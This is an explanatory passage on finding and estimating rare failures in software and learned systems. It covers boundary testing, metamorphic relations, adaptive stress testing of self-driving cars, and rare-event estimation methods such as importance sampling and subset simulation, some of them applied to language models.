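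Real data can also contain well-supported patterns that are misleading. In the mid-1990s, US researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, partly so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below average. Using the score to send these patients home would have denied them that treatment. The team gave up its most accurate model, a neural network, because nobody could tell what else it had learned. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that let doctors read each effect separately. They found the asthma effect again and could remove it by hand.

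Any doctor would have said that asthma raises risk, but the model's score fell for patients with asthma. Medical knowledge can support assuming monotonicity in patients, but the assumption may still be false of the model. Developers can now enforce monotonicity with XGBoost, a popular library for models built from decision trees, which has a setting that forces the output to move in only one direction as a chosen input rises. This setting would suit oxygen in the triage tool, but it would be a mistake for temperature because the tool would have to treat either fever or hypothermia as a good sign.

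### Finding boundaries that nobody wrote down

When the source code is available, a program can sometimes work out the boundaries from it. *Imandra CodeLogician* has a language model translate code into a formal model. A reasoning engine then divides the formal model into regions of similar behaviour and uses it to generate tests. On a benchmark created by CodeLogician's developers, adding the engine closed a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points in how accurately language models reasoned about programs. For the triage tool, this method would suit the hand-written part that checks the operating limits, but not the learned part, which has no list of conditions to translate.

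Other methods need only the ability to run the system. Feldt and Dobslaw proposed in 2019 that testers look for pairs of close inputs with very different outputs. For two inputs *a* and *b*, their measure is

distance between the outputs ÷ distance between *a* and *b*

This ratio of output distance to input distance resembles the slope of a curve, but testers can choose any sensible distance measure, so the outputs can be text. *Automated black-box boundary value detection* illustrates it with a widely copied function that turns a number of bytes into a readable size. The function prints 99,949 as "99.9 kB" and 99,950 as "100.0 kB". If output distance is the difference in text length, this pair scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The pair 99,948 and 99,949 scores 0 because both print "99.9 kB". The pair 99,949 and 99,951 crosses the boundary but scores 0.5 because the inputs are two apart.

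To find such pairs, the program picks a random starting input and then explores around it. With dates, for example, it might start from February 13, 2022 and lower the day in growing steps, to 12, 10, 6 and -2. The last value causes an error, so the program backtracks until it finds the boundary between day 0 and day 1. The choice of starting points matters a great deal. Drawing 64-bit numbers uniformly produces almost only enormous ones, so the researchers had to vary the number of digits to get good results.

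They ran the method for 30 seconds at a time on functions from the core library of Julia, a programming language. It found candidate boundaries in 198 of 259 public functions (76%) and 247 of 354 internal ones (70%). The criterion was easy to meet, because any difference in length between two neighbouring outputs counted. Some findings were still useful. The byte function crashes at about 10^21 bytes because it tries to read a seventh unit prefix from a list of six. It also accepts the value "false" and prints "falseB". Another candidate exposed a mismatch between Julia's behaviour and its documentation.

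These were ordinary functions with at most three whole-number inputs. With a learned model, comparing output lengths would miss a risk score that jumped from 10 to 90, because both numbers have two digits. The difference between the scores would be a better measure. But a score can also cross a cut-off gradually, without a jump. The tester should then search for the model's *decision boundary*, the line between inputs that get one decision and inputs that get another.

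With the invented oxygen score, a tester can find the boundary by repeated halving. The tool chooses "see at once" at 60% but not at 100%, so the decision must change in between. The tester tries 80% (no), 70% (yes), 75% (no), 72% (no) and 71% (no). These five runs place the boundary between 70% and 71%. Both end tests passed, but a nurse would object to a cut-off that low.

Halving finds only one crossing, and this score has three. Starting from 80% and 90% would find another, between 86% and 87%. To search along the boundary, the tester changes the patient's age by a year, finds the nearby cut-off again, and repeats. This gives a curve of cut-off against age, which a clinician can inspect for jumps or a slope in the wrong direction. With twenty inputs, the boundary is a 19-dimensional surface, and this kind of search covers very little of it. Hiroshima University's *How many test cases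 are enough?* describes a method for choosing the boundary tests most likely to find a defect within a fixed budget. Researchers have since extended the method with machine learning that estimates boundaries no specification states.

### Extreme values in an agent's tool calls

An AI agent built on a language model takes requests in ordinary words, which have no obvious highest or lowest value. But the tools it calls often do. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses this to define *boundary coverage*. For every tool parameter, the tester records its name and its minimum and maximum, or representative extremes such as an empty list or the longest permitted text. Then

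boundary coverage = boundaries reached in testing ÷ all recorded boundaries

where a boundary counts as reached if, in at least one run, the agent called the tool with a value at or near it.

Suppose the invented hospital adds an agent that books follow-up appointments. Its booking tool takes a delay of 0 to 90 days, a length of 5 to 120 minutes, and a note of up to 500 characters. If the test runs include a same-day appointment and a five-minute one, but only notes of ordinary length, they cover an extreme value for two of the three inputs, or 67%.

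The definition treats a parameter's minimum and maximum as one boundary, so a test at either end seems to be enough. The hospital could reach 100% coverage without testing a 90-day delay or a two-hour appointment. Counting each end separately would fix this, and coverage in the example would fall to 2 ÷ 6, or 33%.

Reaching the extremes is also harder than in ordinary testing. The tester can't enter 90 days directly and must write a request that leads the agent to choose it. Calling the booking tool directly would test the tool without testing the agent. A 90-day booking counts towards coverage even if the patient needed to come back the next day, because coverage measures only which values the agent has chosen. Other tests have to check whether the choice was right.

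### When nobody knows the right answer

Judging whether an output is correct is hardest at the extremes, where testers often have no reliable oracle. An automated test generator can make the problem worse by presenting a wrong expected result as correct. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, 19.7% of the generated tests did not run successfully, and 15.6% of those failures, or about 3% of all the tests, involved an incorrect expected result.

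Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by using *metamorphic relations*, rules for how a chosen change in the input should affect the output. Bhardwaj describes several kinds of relation for agents. For instance, reordering retrieved documents shouldn't change the facts in an answer, and cleaning data twice should give the same result as cleaning it once. If the triage tool accepts both Fahrenheit and Celsius, entering the same temperature in either unit should produce the same queue.

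The most valuable relation for the triage tool is the earlier one, that a lower oxygen reading must never reduce urgency. With the invented score, lowering the reading from 92% to 84% moves the patient from "see at once" to "within the hour", which violates the relation and exposes the dip. Lowering it from 100% straight to 60% misses the dip, because urgency rises as it should. Whether the test finds the fault therefore depends on the size and position of the step as much as on the relation.

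With only three inputs, the tester doesn't have to choose which values to test. Lowering oxygen one point at a time for every possible age and temperature takes 539,720 comparisons, which is little work for a computer. In the invented score, only two steps would fail for a 45-year-old at 37 °C, the one from 87% to 86% and the one from 82% to 81%.

A relation can also extend the few answers experts are sure of. If a panel of nurses agrees that this patient must be seen at once at 88%, the patient must also be seen at once at every lower reading. That one judgement gives the expected queue for 28 more tests, from 87% down to 60%, where the hospital may have no past patients to learn from.

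However, testers need to check each relation separately. Bhardwaj suggests that a small amount of noise in the input should leave the verdict on an agent unchanged. That seems reasonable for the choice of queue except at a decision boundary, where a small change is supposed to alter the outcome. Under the hospital's old rule, patients at 89% and 90% belonged in different queues. A workable version for triage would allow a one-point change to move a patient to the next queue but never from "see at once" to "can wait".

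Age is harder still, because infections tend to cause less fever in the very old. The same temperature can therefore mean different things at 45 and at 95, and clinicians would have to say whether urgency should rise or fall with age. They would readily say that asthma shouldn't lower a pneumonia patient's predicted risk. A tester would have caught the 1990s model's error by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in each patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell, but only if they had thought to include asthma among the relations to test.

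## Searching for extreme inputs nobody has listed

A range describes a single reading, but some failures depend on how a situation develops. Suppose the invented triage tool keeps reading the oxygen sensor while patients wait. A patient's true oxygen level falls from 96% to 84% over twenty minutes, but a faulty clip overstates it by more and more, so the tool keeps receiving 95% or 96%. Every input is ordinary, so a table of highest and lowest values would not include this case. Testers have to find it in past records, think of it themselves, or have a computer search for it.

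### Recordings, experts and simulators

Mining recorded data means filtering it for unusual or dangerous moments. In driving, a common filter is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Rahmani and colleagues report that a cut-off of two seconds worked best for finding near misses between vehicles and pedestrians. Other methods estimate how often each speed or distance occurs and look near the edges of the distribution. Some assume that these quantities vary independently, which is doubtful when drivers react to each other.

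Recorded driving events are clearly possible because they happened, but recordings contain only what happened where and when the recording vehicles drove. Many driving datasets come from Europe and North America, and older ones lack newer road users such as delivery robots.

Experts can describe situations that no dataset contains. They start from traffic rules, crash causes or known weaknesses of the system, write the situation down in a standard form, and then judge whether it is common and severe enough to matter. One of the survey's examples is a car turning right at night where parked vehicles hide a cycle path. Experts can also go beyond recorded values. If the hardest braking on record is 4.6 m/s², they might test 6 m/s². They can also combine conditions. Another of the survey's examples combines rain of at least 20 mm an hour, a bend with a radius of at most 100 m, a speed of at least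 100 km/h, and a vehicle braking further ahead.

Experts risk inventing what the survey calls "imaginary edge cases". Rahmani and colleagues suggest using real-world data to check that a case exists or is reasonably probable. This is sensible but awkward, since experts were asked in order to find cases missing from the data.

A simulator can produce far more cases than either method, including crashes that nobody could stage safely, but its simulated sensors and people may not behave like real ones. Testers also can't tell what share of all edge cases a generator has found, because no complete list exists.

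### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

Drawing simulated situations at random is inefficient if failures are rare. Adaptive stress testing uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one. Researchers first applied it in 2015, to a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a car approaching a crosswalk. It works like this:

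1. The tester supplies a simulator and defines a failure, such as any collision. The search program can reset the simulator, advance it by one step, and ask whether the run has ended. It doesn't need to see how the driving software works, so it can treat the simulator as a black box.
2. At each step, the search program chooses the disturbances. For each pedestrian in the crosswalk experiments, these are six numbers: acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, again in two directions each. Nothing else in the simulation is random, so repeating the same disturbances reproduces the same run.
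3. The simulator advances and reports whether a failure has occurred and how likely the disturbances were under a model of normal behaviour.
4. The search program converts this report into a reward, and over many runs it learns which disturbances earn the most.
5. The output is the path to failure with the highest total reward, which testers treat as the most likely failure.

The reward in the crosswalk experiments has three parts:

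| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run reaches a failure | 0 |
| The run ends without one | -10,000 - 1,000 × distance between car and pedestrian |
| Any other step | -log(1 + M) |

M is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a disturbance is from the expected one relative to the usual spread. The large penalty makes any run that ends in a collision score higher than any run that doesn't. The distance term guides the search towards a collision by raising the score as the pedestrian ends up closer to the car. A run that ends with the pedestrian 2 m away scores -12,000, against -15,000 at 5 m. Among runs that end in a collision, only the last row matters, so the one with the least unusual behaviour scores highest.

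Koren and colleagues describe M as a proxy for probability, but it can rank failures wrongly. Suppose a pedestrian could reach the car's path through either ten small changes of pace, each with M = 1, or one lunge with M = 10. The small changes receive a total penalty of 10 × log 2 = 6.9 and the lunge receives log 11 = 2.4, so the search ranks the lunge above them. But the experiments model pedestrians with a bell curve, under which likelihood is proportional to e^(-M²/2), so the ten small changes are about e^45 times more likely than the lunge. Penalising M² would put them in the right order.

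### The crosswalk experiments of 2018

The car in these experiments aimed for 25 miles an hour on a road with no other traffic. Koren and colleagues controlled it with a simple rule for following other vehicles, which they modified to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The researchers knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would exploit the flaw.

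The experiments compared two search methods. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible sequences and explores the promising branches. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision, as the experiments measured likelihood.

| Starting positions | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps | Reinforcement learning: reward |
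|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | -131 | 800,000 | -62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | -38 | 800,000 | -1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | -161 | 1 million | -52 |

Koren and colleagues write that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did. That is true of the first and third rows, but the figure for the second is 43%. The tree-search figures are the average for a single run multiplied by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. In the second row, a single tree search found a collision after about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than the 800,000 that reinforcement learning needed. The evidence that reinforcement learning found better-scoring collisions is stronger. Tree search scored lower partly because it did not reduce small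 sensor errors to zero, but without those errors its rewards would still have been only -71, -15 and -104.

Only the middle scenario revealed a problem to fix in the car. The pedestrian walked normally into the road, and the car reacted too late because it had not been monitoring the curb. In the other two scenarios, Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian, who turned towards the car.

### Unavoidable crashes and repeated ones

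Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) raised this as a general objection in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. The search tends to return crashes that the car could not have avoided, and it tends to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. Both problems follow from the reward. If any collision counts, a pedestrian walking into a stopped car earns the same reward as a car running someone over, and once the search has found an easy collision, it gains nothing by looking for a different one.

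To deal with unavoidable crashes, they gave full reward for a crash only if the car had broken driving rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run. The rules came from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, under which no collisions would occur if everyone obeyed. They trained one search with the original reward and another with the new one, then drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash. With the new reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every crash, and in most crashes it did so for more than a quarter of the run.

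This is partly by construction, because the new reward favored exactly such crashes. The more useful finding is that such crashes existed, including one in which sensor errors led the car not to stop for a pedestrian walking out in front of it. The rules also need settings, such as the car's reaction time, and Corso and colleagues warn that these affect which failures the search finds.

To reduce repetition, they added a bonus for each failure equal to a multiple of the average distance between its path and the paths of failures already found. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, counting it as a failure if a car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. Each version of the search returned 25 failures:

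| Kind of failure | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| The lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

The bonus clearly helped, but pedestrians still caused the failure in 60% of the results. Distance between paths is also an imperfect measure of variety, because a car that ignores the curb can hit people in many places, and one change would fix all of those failures. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work.

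Newer work handles both problems differently. According to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), one measure of a generated scenario is whether a plausible driving solution exists, which rules out hopeless situations without assigning blame. *DreamTest* (2026), a method for testing agents trained by reinforcement learning, addresses a different kind of repetition. A search that starts from known failures may appear successful by replaying them, so *DreamTest* counts only new failures. It also reruns each case on the final version of the agent, because a failure recorded during training may no longer occur.

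*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision-avoidance system, with the search steering several other ships. The reward discourages abrupt changes of course so that these ships behave more like real traffic. Different companies may supply the parts of such a simulation and hide their workings, so the search program keeps a memory of earlier observations to make up for the missing information. Sitorus and colleagues could also use the trained search on another version of the collision-avoidance system, which would be convenient after a software update.

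### Language models that write the scenarios

A language model can propose test situations from a written description of a system, without millions of training runs. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, built a tool that does this entirely on a laptop, so companies don't have to send safety data to a cloud provider. They tested it on a simulated robot in a circular room. The robot had learned by trial and error to visit up to 20 numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles.

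One language model drafts four room layouts at a time from descriptions of the room, the robot and the safety requirements. A second model criticises them and the first revises them. Ordinary software checks the format, then the robot attempts each layout 50 times. If it completes 45 or fewer attempts, collides more than 24 times, or reaches less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the program prompts the first model for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompts for something new.

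Hodge and colleagues compared the language models' layouts with layouts from two random generators, using 512 layouts and 25,600 runs for each method. The robot completed 82.0% of runs on random layouts with 1 to 10 obstacles and 79.6% on those with 5 to 10. It completed fewer runs and collided more often on the language models' layouts.

However, the language models usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most that the instructions allowed. A tester could have picked those values without AI. Hodge and colleagues did not compare these layouts with random ones that had the same numbers of obstacles and tiles, so it is unclear how much the models' arrangements contributed. Some layouts had more than 10 obstacles despite the instructions, so any failures in them fall outside the limits set for the test.

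The written descriptions of the layouts help engineers group failures. Two of the three worst layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, which gives engineers something specific to investigate. But the descriptions can also mislead. One of these two layouts was a revision of the other, and according to its description, the change improved reliability and reduced crashes. Collisions fell from 144 to 89 over the 50 runs, but the number of runs in which the robot ran out of time or went to the wrong tile rose from 7 to 22.

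The language models also covered less of the room than the random generators did, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) supports this advice. It warns that the hardest tasks may not expose every failure, and recommends spreading tests evenly when nobody knows where the failures are.

### When the sensor checks pass and the drone crashes

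Many vehicles check incoming sensor data before acting on it. In *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, Panda (2026) tested whether passing those checks is enough. A simulated drone used a learned navigation policy to reach a goal among other moving aircraft. Panda searched for the sensor disturbances that did the most damage to the mission while still passing the drone's integrity checks.

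With the disturbances it found, mission success fell from about 98% to between 28% and 29%, and the median collision rate rose from 2% to between 70% and 72%. Because the inputs are adversarial, these figures show how bad a deliberate attack could be. They don't measure how often such errors arise by accident.

A check on one part of a system can work as designed while the whole system fails. The integrity checks test whether the data are consistent, not whether the navigation policy can fly safely with whatever error remains. Testers therefore can't infer safety from the sensor checks and have to run complete missions. In the same way, a pulse rate typed into the triage tool's oxygen field gets past the limits check.

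### Could it really happen?

A failure is of little use to engineers if the situation is impossible. For driving, testers can begin with physics. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, check whether a vehicle's tyres could provide the necessary grip:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ÷ g ≤ 0.8

Here a_x is acceleration along the road, a_y is acceleration sideways, g is the acceleration of gravity, and 0.8 is the friction coefficient for dry asphalt. The experts' combination of rain, bend and speed is close to or over this limit. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, a flat bend with a radius of 100 m requires a sideways acceleration of 27.8² ÷ 100 = 7.7 m/s², or 0.79 g. That is barely possible on a dry road, and the scenario specifies heavy rain. If the car also brakes at 3 m/s² because of the traffic ahead, the total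 is 0.84 g, which exceeds the limit even on a dry road. The car would probably slide off the road whatever its software did.

Mammen and colleagues also set limits on sideways acceleration (3 m/s²) and on how abruptly it changes. They applied all three checks to a generator trained on about 44,600 real manoeuvres from German highways. Some real manoeuvres failed, so the researchers compared the generated manoeuvres' pass rate with the real ones' instead of expecting 100%. A similar rate means the generator has reproduced real driving, including its aggressive moments, while a much lower rate means it has learned badly, even if its output looks realistic.

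Testers should be careful about using these limits as a filter. The 3 m/s² limit describes comfortable highway driving, and a driver swerving to avoid a child may well exceed it. Filtering out every such manoeuvre would make the tests less useful.

Keeping test scenarios physically realistic doesn't have to mean finding fewer failures. *ScenePilot* (2026) compares its scenario generator with another, ChatScene, excluding the last 0.8 seconds before each crash. Its generator produced fewer physically invalid frames and still caused more collisions.

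People can judge things that are hard to write as equations, such as whether an obstacle looks out of place. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), five people rated 250 synthetic driving images for realism and plausibility, without being told which images were real. On both scales, 228 images (91.2%) had a median score of at least 4 out of 5. In *From Particles to Perils* (2026), 30 experienced drivers watched 12 videos and rated how realistically the surrounding vehicles moved. But a manoeuvre can look realistic and still need more grip than a tyre has, so human ratings can't replace the physical checks.

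The share of generated inputs that are invalid varies widely with the generator and with how validity is judged. In older work on images of digits, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) found that some settings produced more than 90% invalid images, and that one generator produced only invalid images. It judged validity with a neural network that flagged images unlike the training data. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested five generators, using two automatic checks and 220 people to judge the images. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the permitted labels. The automatic checks passed 84% of the images.

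The automatic judges were sometimes far too strict. One judge accepted only 37% of the handwritten digits from a generator called DLFuzz, but whenever two human assessors agreed about an image, they accepted it. An automatic filter can therefore discard good edge cases because they are unusual.

Riccio and Tonella also found that these generators can report a mistake when the classifier is right. The generators start from an image with a known label and change it until the classifier gives a different answer, but the change may also alter the correct label. Among valid images of house numbers, only 38% on average kept their original label. In the rest, a "5" might have become something that people read as a "1", so a classifier that said "1" was correct. The same thing could happen in triage. Under the hospital's old rule, a patient at 95% oxygen can wait and a patient at 94% must be seen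 within the hour. If a generator lowered the reading from 95% to 94% but kept the original expected queue, it would report a failure when the tool was right.

### What a search proves

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish three tasks. *Falsification* means finding any situation in which the system violates a requirement. *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the most probable violation. *Failure probability estimation* means calculating how often violations occur.

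One valid counterexample is enough to falsify a claim. If the simulated car hits a pedestrian who is walking normally, the claim that it always avoids such pedestrians is false, at least in the simulator. Engineers still have to reproduce the failure on a test track or with real equipment to learn whether the simulator caused it.

Finding the most likely failure doesn't reveal the overall failure rate, because thousands of less likely failures may together be more probable than the most likely one. Estimating that rate requires other methods, such as importance sampling, which samples dangerous cases more often than they would normally occur and then corrects for the oversampling.

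A search that finds no failures is even weaker evidence, because the result depends on the search as well as on the system. Sitorus and colleagues describe a system as "deemed safe" if a finite search finds no failure or if its estimated failure probability is low enough, and the first condition is too generous. In Corso and colleagues' example with two cars, the search with the original reward returned 25 failures, none of them the cars' fault, so an engineer who discarded the unavoidable failures would have had nothing left to fix. With a different reward and the same number of iterations, the search found ten failures that the cars had caused.

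## Estimating how often an extreme failure will happen

A search that only looks for failures doesn't show whether a failure affects one patient in a thousand or one in ten million. To calculate that probability, testers must first state which inputs can occur and how often each does, which is called the *reference distribution*. For the invented triage tool, it might be last year's arrivals at one city hospital. The resulting probability would hold only for patients like those, so the hospital in the ski town would need its own figure.

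### Counting failures

The simplest method is plain sampling. The tester draws inputs at random from the reference distribution, runs the system on each, and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. If nothing fails, the estimate is zero, which is probably too low. It is more useful to ask how high the failure probability *p* could be without making *n* clean runs surprising. If runs fail independently, the chance of *n* clean ones is (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking natural logarithms gives

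n × log(1 - p) = log 0.05 ≈ -3

For small *p*, log(1 - p) is close to -p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the tool fails on fewer than about one patient in a thousand. The tester would need 3 million clean runs to show that it fails on fewer than one in a million.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested language models on school mathematics questions. When a million runs produced no failures, they reported an upper limit of 5.3 × 10^-6 on the failure rate, instead of the 3 × 10^-6 that the rule of three gives. Their limit is higher because they used a 99% interval with 0.5% left at each end, so log 0.005, about -5.3, replaces log 0.05, about -3.

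Estimating a probability takes many more runs than putting a limit on it. The typical error of a plain estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is about 1/√(np). O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, therefore put the number of runs needed for a relative error of *e* at about

1 ÷ (p × e²)

Estimating a failure probability p with a relative error of 10% takes 100/p runs, enough to see about 100 failures. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is 10^8 runs, which would take more than three years at one run per second.

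### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Plain sampling spends nearly all its runs on ordinary inputs. Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for having done so. Each failing input *x* counts not as 1 but as

weight = probability of x under the reference distribution ÷ probability of x under the new one

The tester adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of runs. An input that the new distribution produces 1,000 times as often as the reference distribution does gets a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is right on average. This works only if the new distribution can produce every failure that the reference distribution can.

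Suppose one arriving patient in 10,000 is colder than 32 °C, and the triage tool wrongly sends a fifth of these patients to "can wait". The failure probability is 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, so plain sampling would need 5 million runs for a 10% error. The tester instead builds a sample in which half the patients are that cold. Each cold patient then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 runs produce 100 failures, the estimate is

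100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002

and its relative error is just under 10%.

The tester saved all those runs by knowing where the failures were. Suppose the tool also fails on one warmer patient in 100,000, which raises the true probability to 0.00003. The 500 or so warmer patients in the sample will almost certainly include no such failure, and the estimate will be a third too low. In the rare sample that does include one, that patient's weight of about 2 will make the estimate roughly 100 times larger. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the true probability, but a tester who runs the test once will probably get the lower figure and see no sign that it is wrong.

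When nobody knows where the failures are, a program can try to learn a good distribution. In the *cross-entropy method*, it runs a batch of cases, picks out the most dangerous, shifts the distribution towards them, and repeats. O'Kelly and colleagues used this method in 2018 to test self-driving software on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Their reference distribution came from models trained to imitate drivers in recorded traffic. Under the learned distribution, other cars boxed in the test car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster.

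Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. For the rarest events in one comparison, 100,000 plain runs gave a probability of (20 ± 14) × 10^-6, based on just two events. The same number of runs with importance sampling gave (20 ± 9) × 10^-6, about as precise as 250,000 plain runs. Both estimates depend on the model of traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate how people really drive, and that their recordings don't show how people drive around self-driving cars.

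### Reaching a rare failure in stages

An event with a probability of 0.1 is much easier to sample than a one-in-a-million event. *Subset simulation*, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, therefore reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. It needs a measure of severity to distinguish near misses from ordinary cases.

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often the triage tool would leave a patient with dangerously low oxygen waiting for two hours or more. The tester simulates 1,000 arrivals from the reference distribution and ranks them by how long such a patient waits. If the wait is at least 20 minutes in the worst 100, the probability of a wait that long is about 0.1.

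The program then makes small random changes to those 100 cases to generate 900 more. It rejects any change that brings the wait below 20 minutes. It also accepts or rejects changes according to how likely the new conditions are, so that common conditions remain common among the long waits. When it rejects a change, it counts the old case again. The worst 100 of these 1,000 cases set the next threshold.

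| Level | Wait reached by the worst 100 | New runs | Probability of a wait at least this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 35 minutes | 900 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 50 minutes | 900 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 70 minutes | 900 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 90 minutes | 900 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 120 minutes | 900 | 0.000001 |

Multiplying the six probabilities of 0.1 gives an estimate of one in a million from 5,500 runs. This estimate is less precise than the one from 10^8 plain runs above. Each level has a relative error of about 9.5%, and over six independent levels these errors combine to √6 × 9.5%, or about 23%. The true error is larger because many cases at each level are slightly altered copies of one another. Still, plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for a 23% error.

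The method depends on near misses leading to failures. If a software fault in the tool makes some patients wait two hours but never causes a 20-minute wait, the early levels won't reveal it. The 100 cases kept at the first level may all be patients with faulty sensors, and small changes to those cases won't produce a different kind of patient.

In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) tried splitting, a close relative of subset simulation. They simulated a highway lane change in which errors in the car's perception could make it break traffic rules. At each stage, their program discarded the 25 safest of 250 simulations and replaced each with a copy of a more dangerous one, rerun from the moment that simulation crossed the current threshold. They compared the results with plain sampling and with importance sampling that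 used a learned distribution.

| Traffic rule | 100,000 plain runs | 250 plain runs | Importance sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.012 | 7.1 × 10^-6 | 0.0088 |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.0020 | 0 | 7.6 × 10^-22 | 0.0015 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 0.0036 | 0 | 4.4 × 10^-18 | 0.0047 |
| Don't go faster than traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0 | 0 | 0.00035 |

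Importance sampling did very badly. For the rule on holding up traffic, it found more violations as it learned, but its estimate of their probability fell. It had apparently concentrated on a few very unlikely violations and missed the common ones. A tester watching the number of violations rise would have thought it was working. Splitting did much better, but its estimate for the rarest rule was about seven times too high. Its results also depended on how many simulations it discarded at each stage. With some settings, every remaining simulation had the same score and the program could not continue. Innes and Ramamoorthy did not give the methods equal numbers of simulations, so the table shows which ones went wrong but not which was most efficient.

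### How often language models run on

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) applies subset simulation to language models, using a method called RareTrap. One of the failures it measures is runaway length, an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Such answers cost the provider money and may be useless to the person waiting. Length suits subset simulation because a program can count tokens, and an answer of 8,000 tokens is clearly closer to failure than one of 800.

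A reference distribution is harder to define for prompts, since text has no natural bell curve. RareTrap starts with 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the space where a small language model represents its vocabulary, and the token nearest each point becomes part of the prompt. Anyone with the formula can draw from the same distribution, and the program can change a prompt slightly by changing the numbers slightly. The resulting prompts are essentially random strings of tokens.

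For each model, the researchers first tried 200 prompts. If at least 20 led to runaway answers, they stopped and reported the proportion. Otherwise they increased the sample to 1,000 and continued in levels. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, a tenth of the first 1,000 answers reached 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. At the fourth level, the proportion reaching 20,000 was about 0.335, so the estimate was

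0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

after 3,700 runs. The same number of plain runs would have produced about one runaway answer on average.

The table gives estimates for 10 models whose weights anyone can download and for two commercial models that newer releases have since overtaken. The middle column uses the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, for every system. The last column uses each system's own vocabulary, where the researchers tried that.

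| Model | Runaway answers, common prompts | Runaway answers, own vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 1.3% | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.93% | 54.5% |
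| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (commercial) | 0.034% | – |

Phi-4-reasoning's 100% rate comes from 200 runaway answers out of 200. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

The two columns show how much the reference distribution matters. Changing the source of the prompts cut the probability for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 from more than half to less than 1%, and raised Mistral's nearly fivefold. Eshra and colleagues say that these figures are not estimates of how often users will see the problem. The shared prompts allow a comparison between models, but a different shared vocabulary could change the size of the gaps and perhaps the models' ranking.

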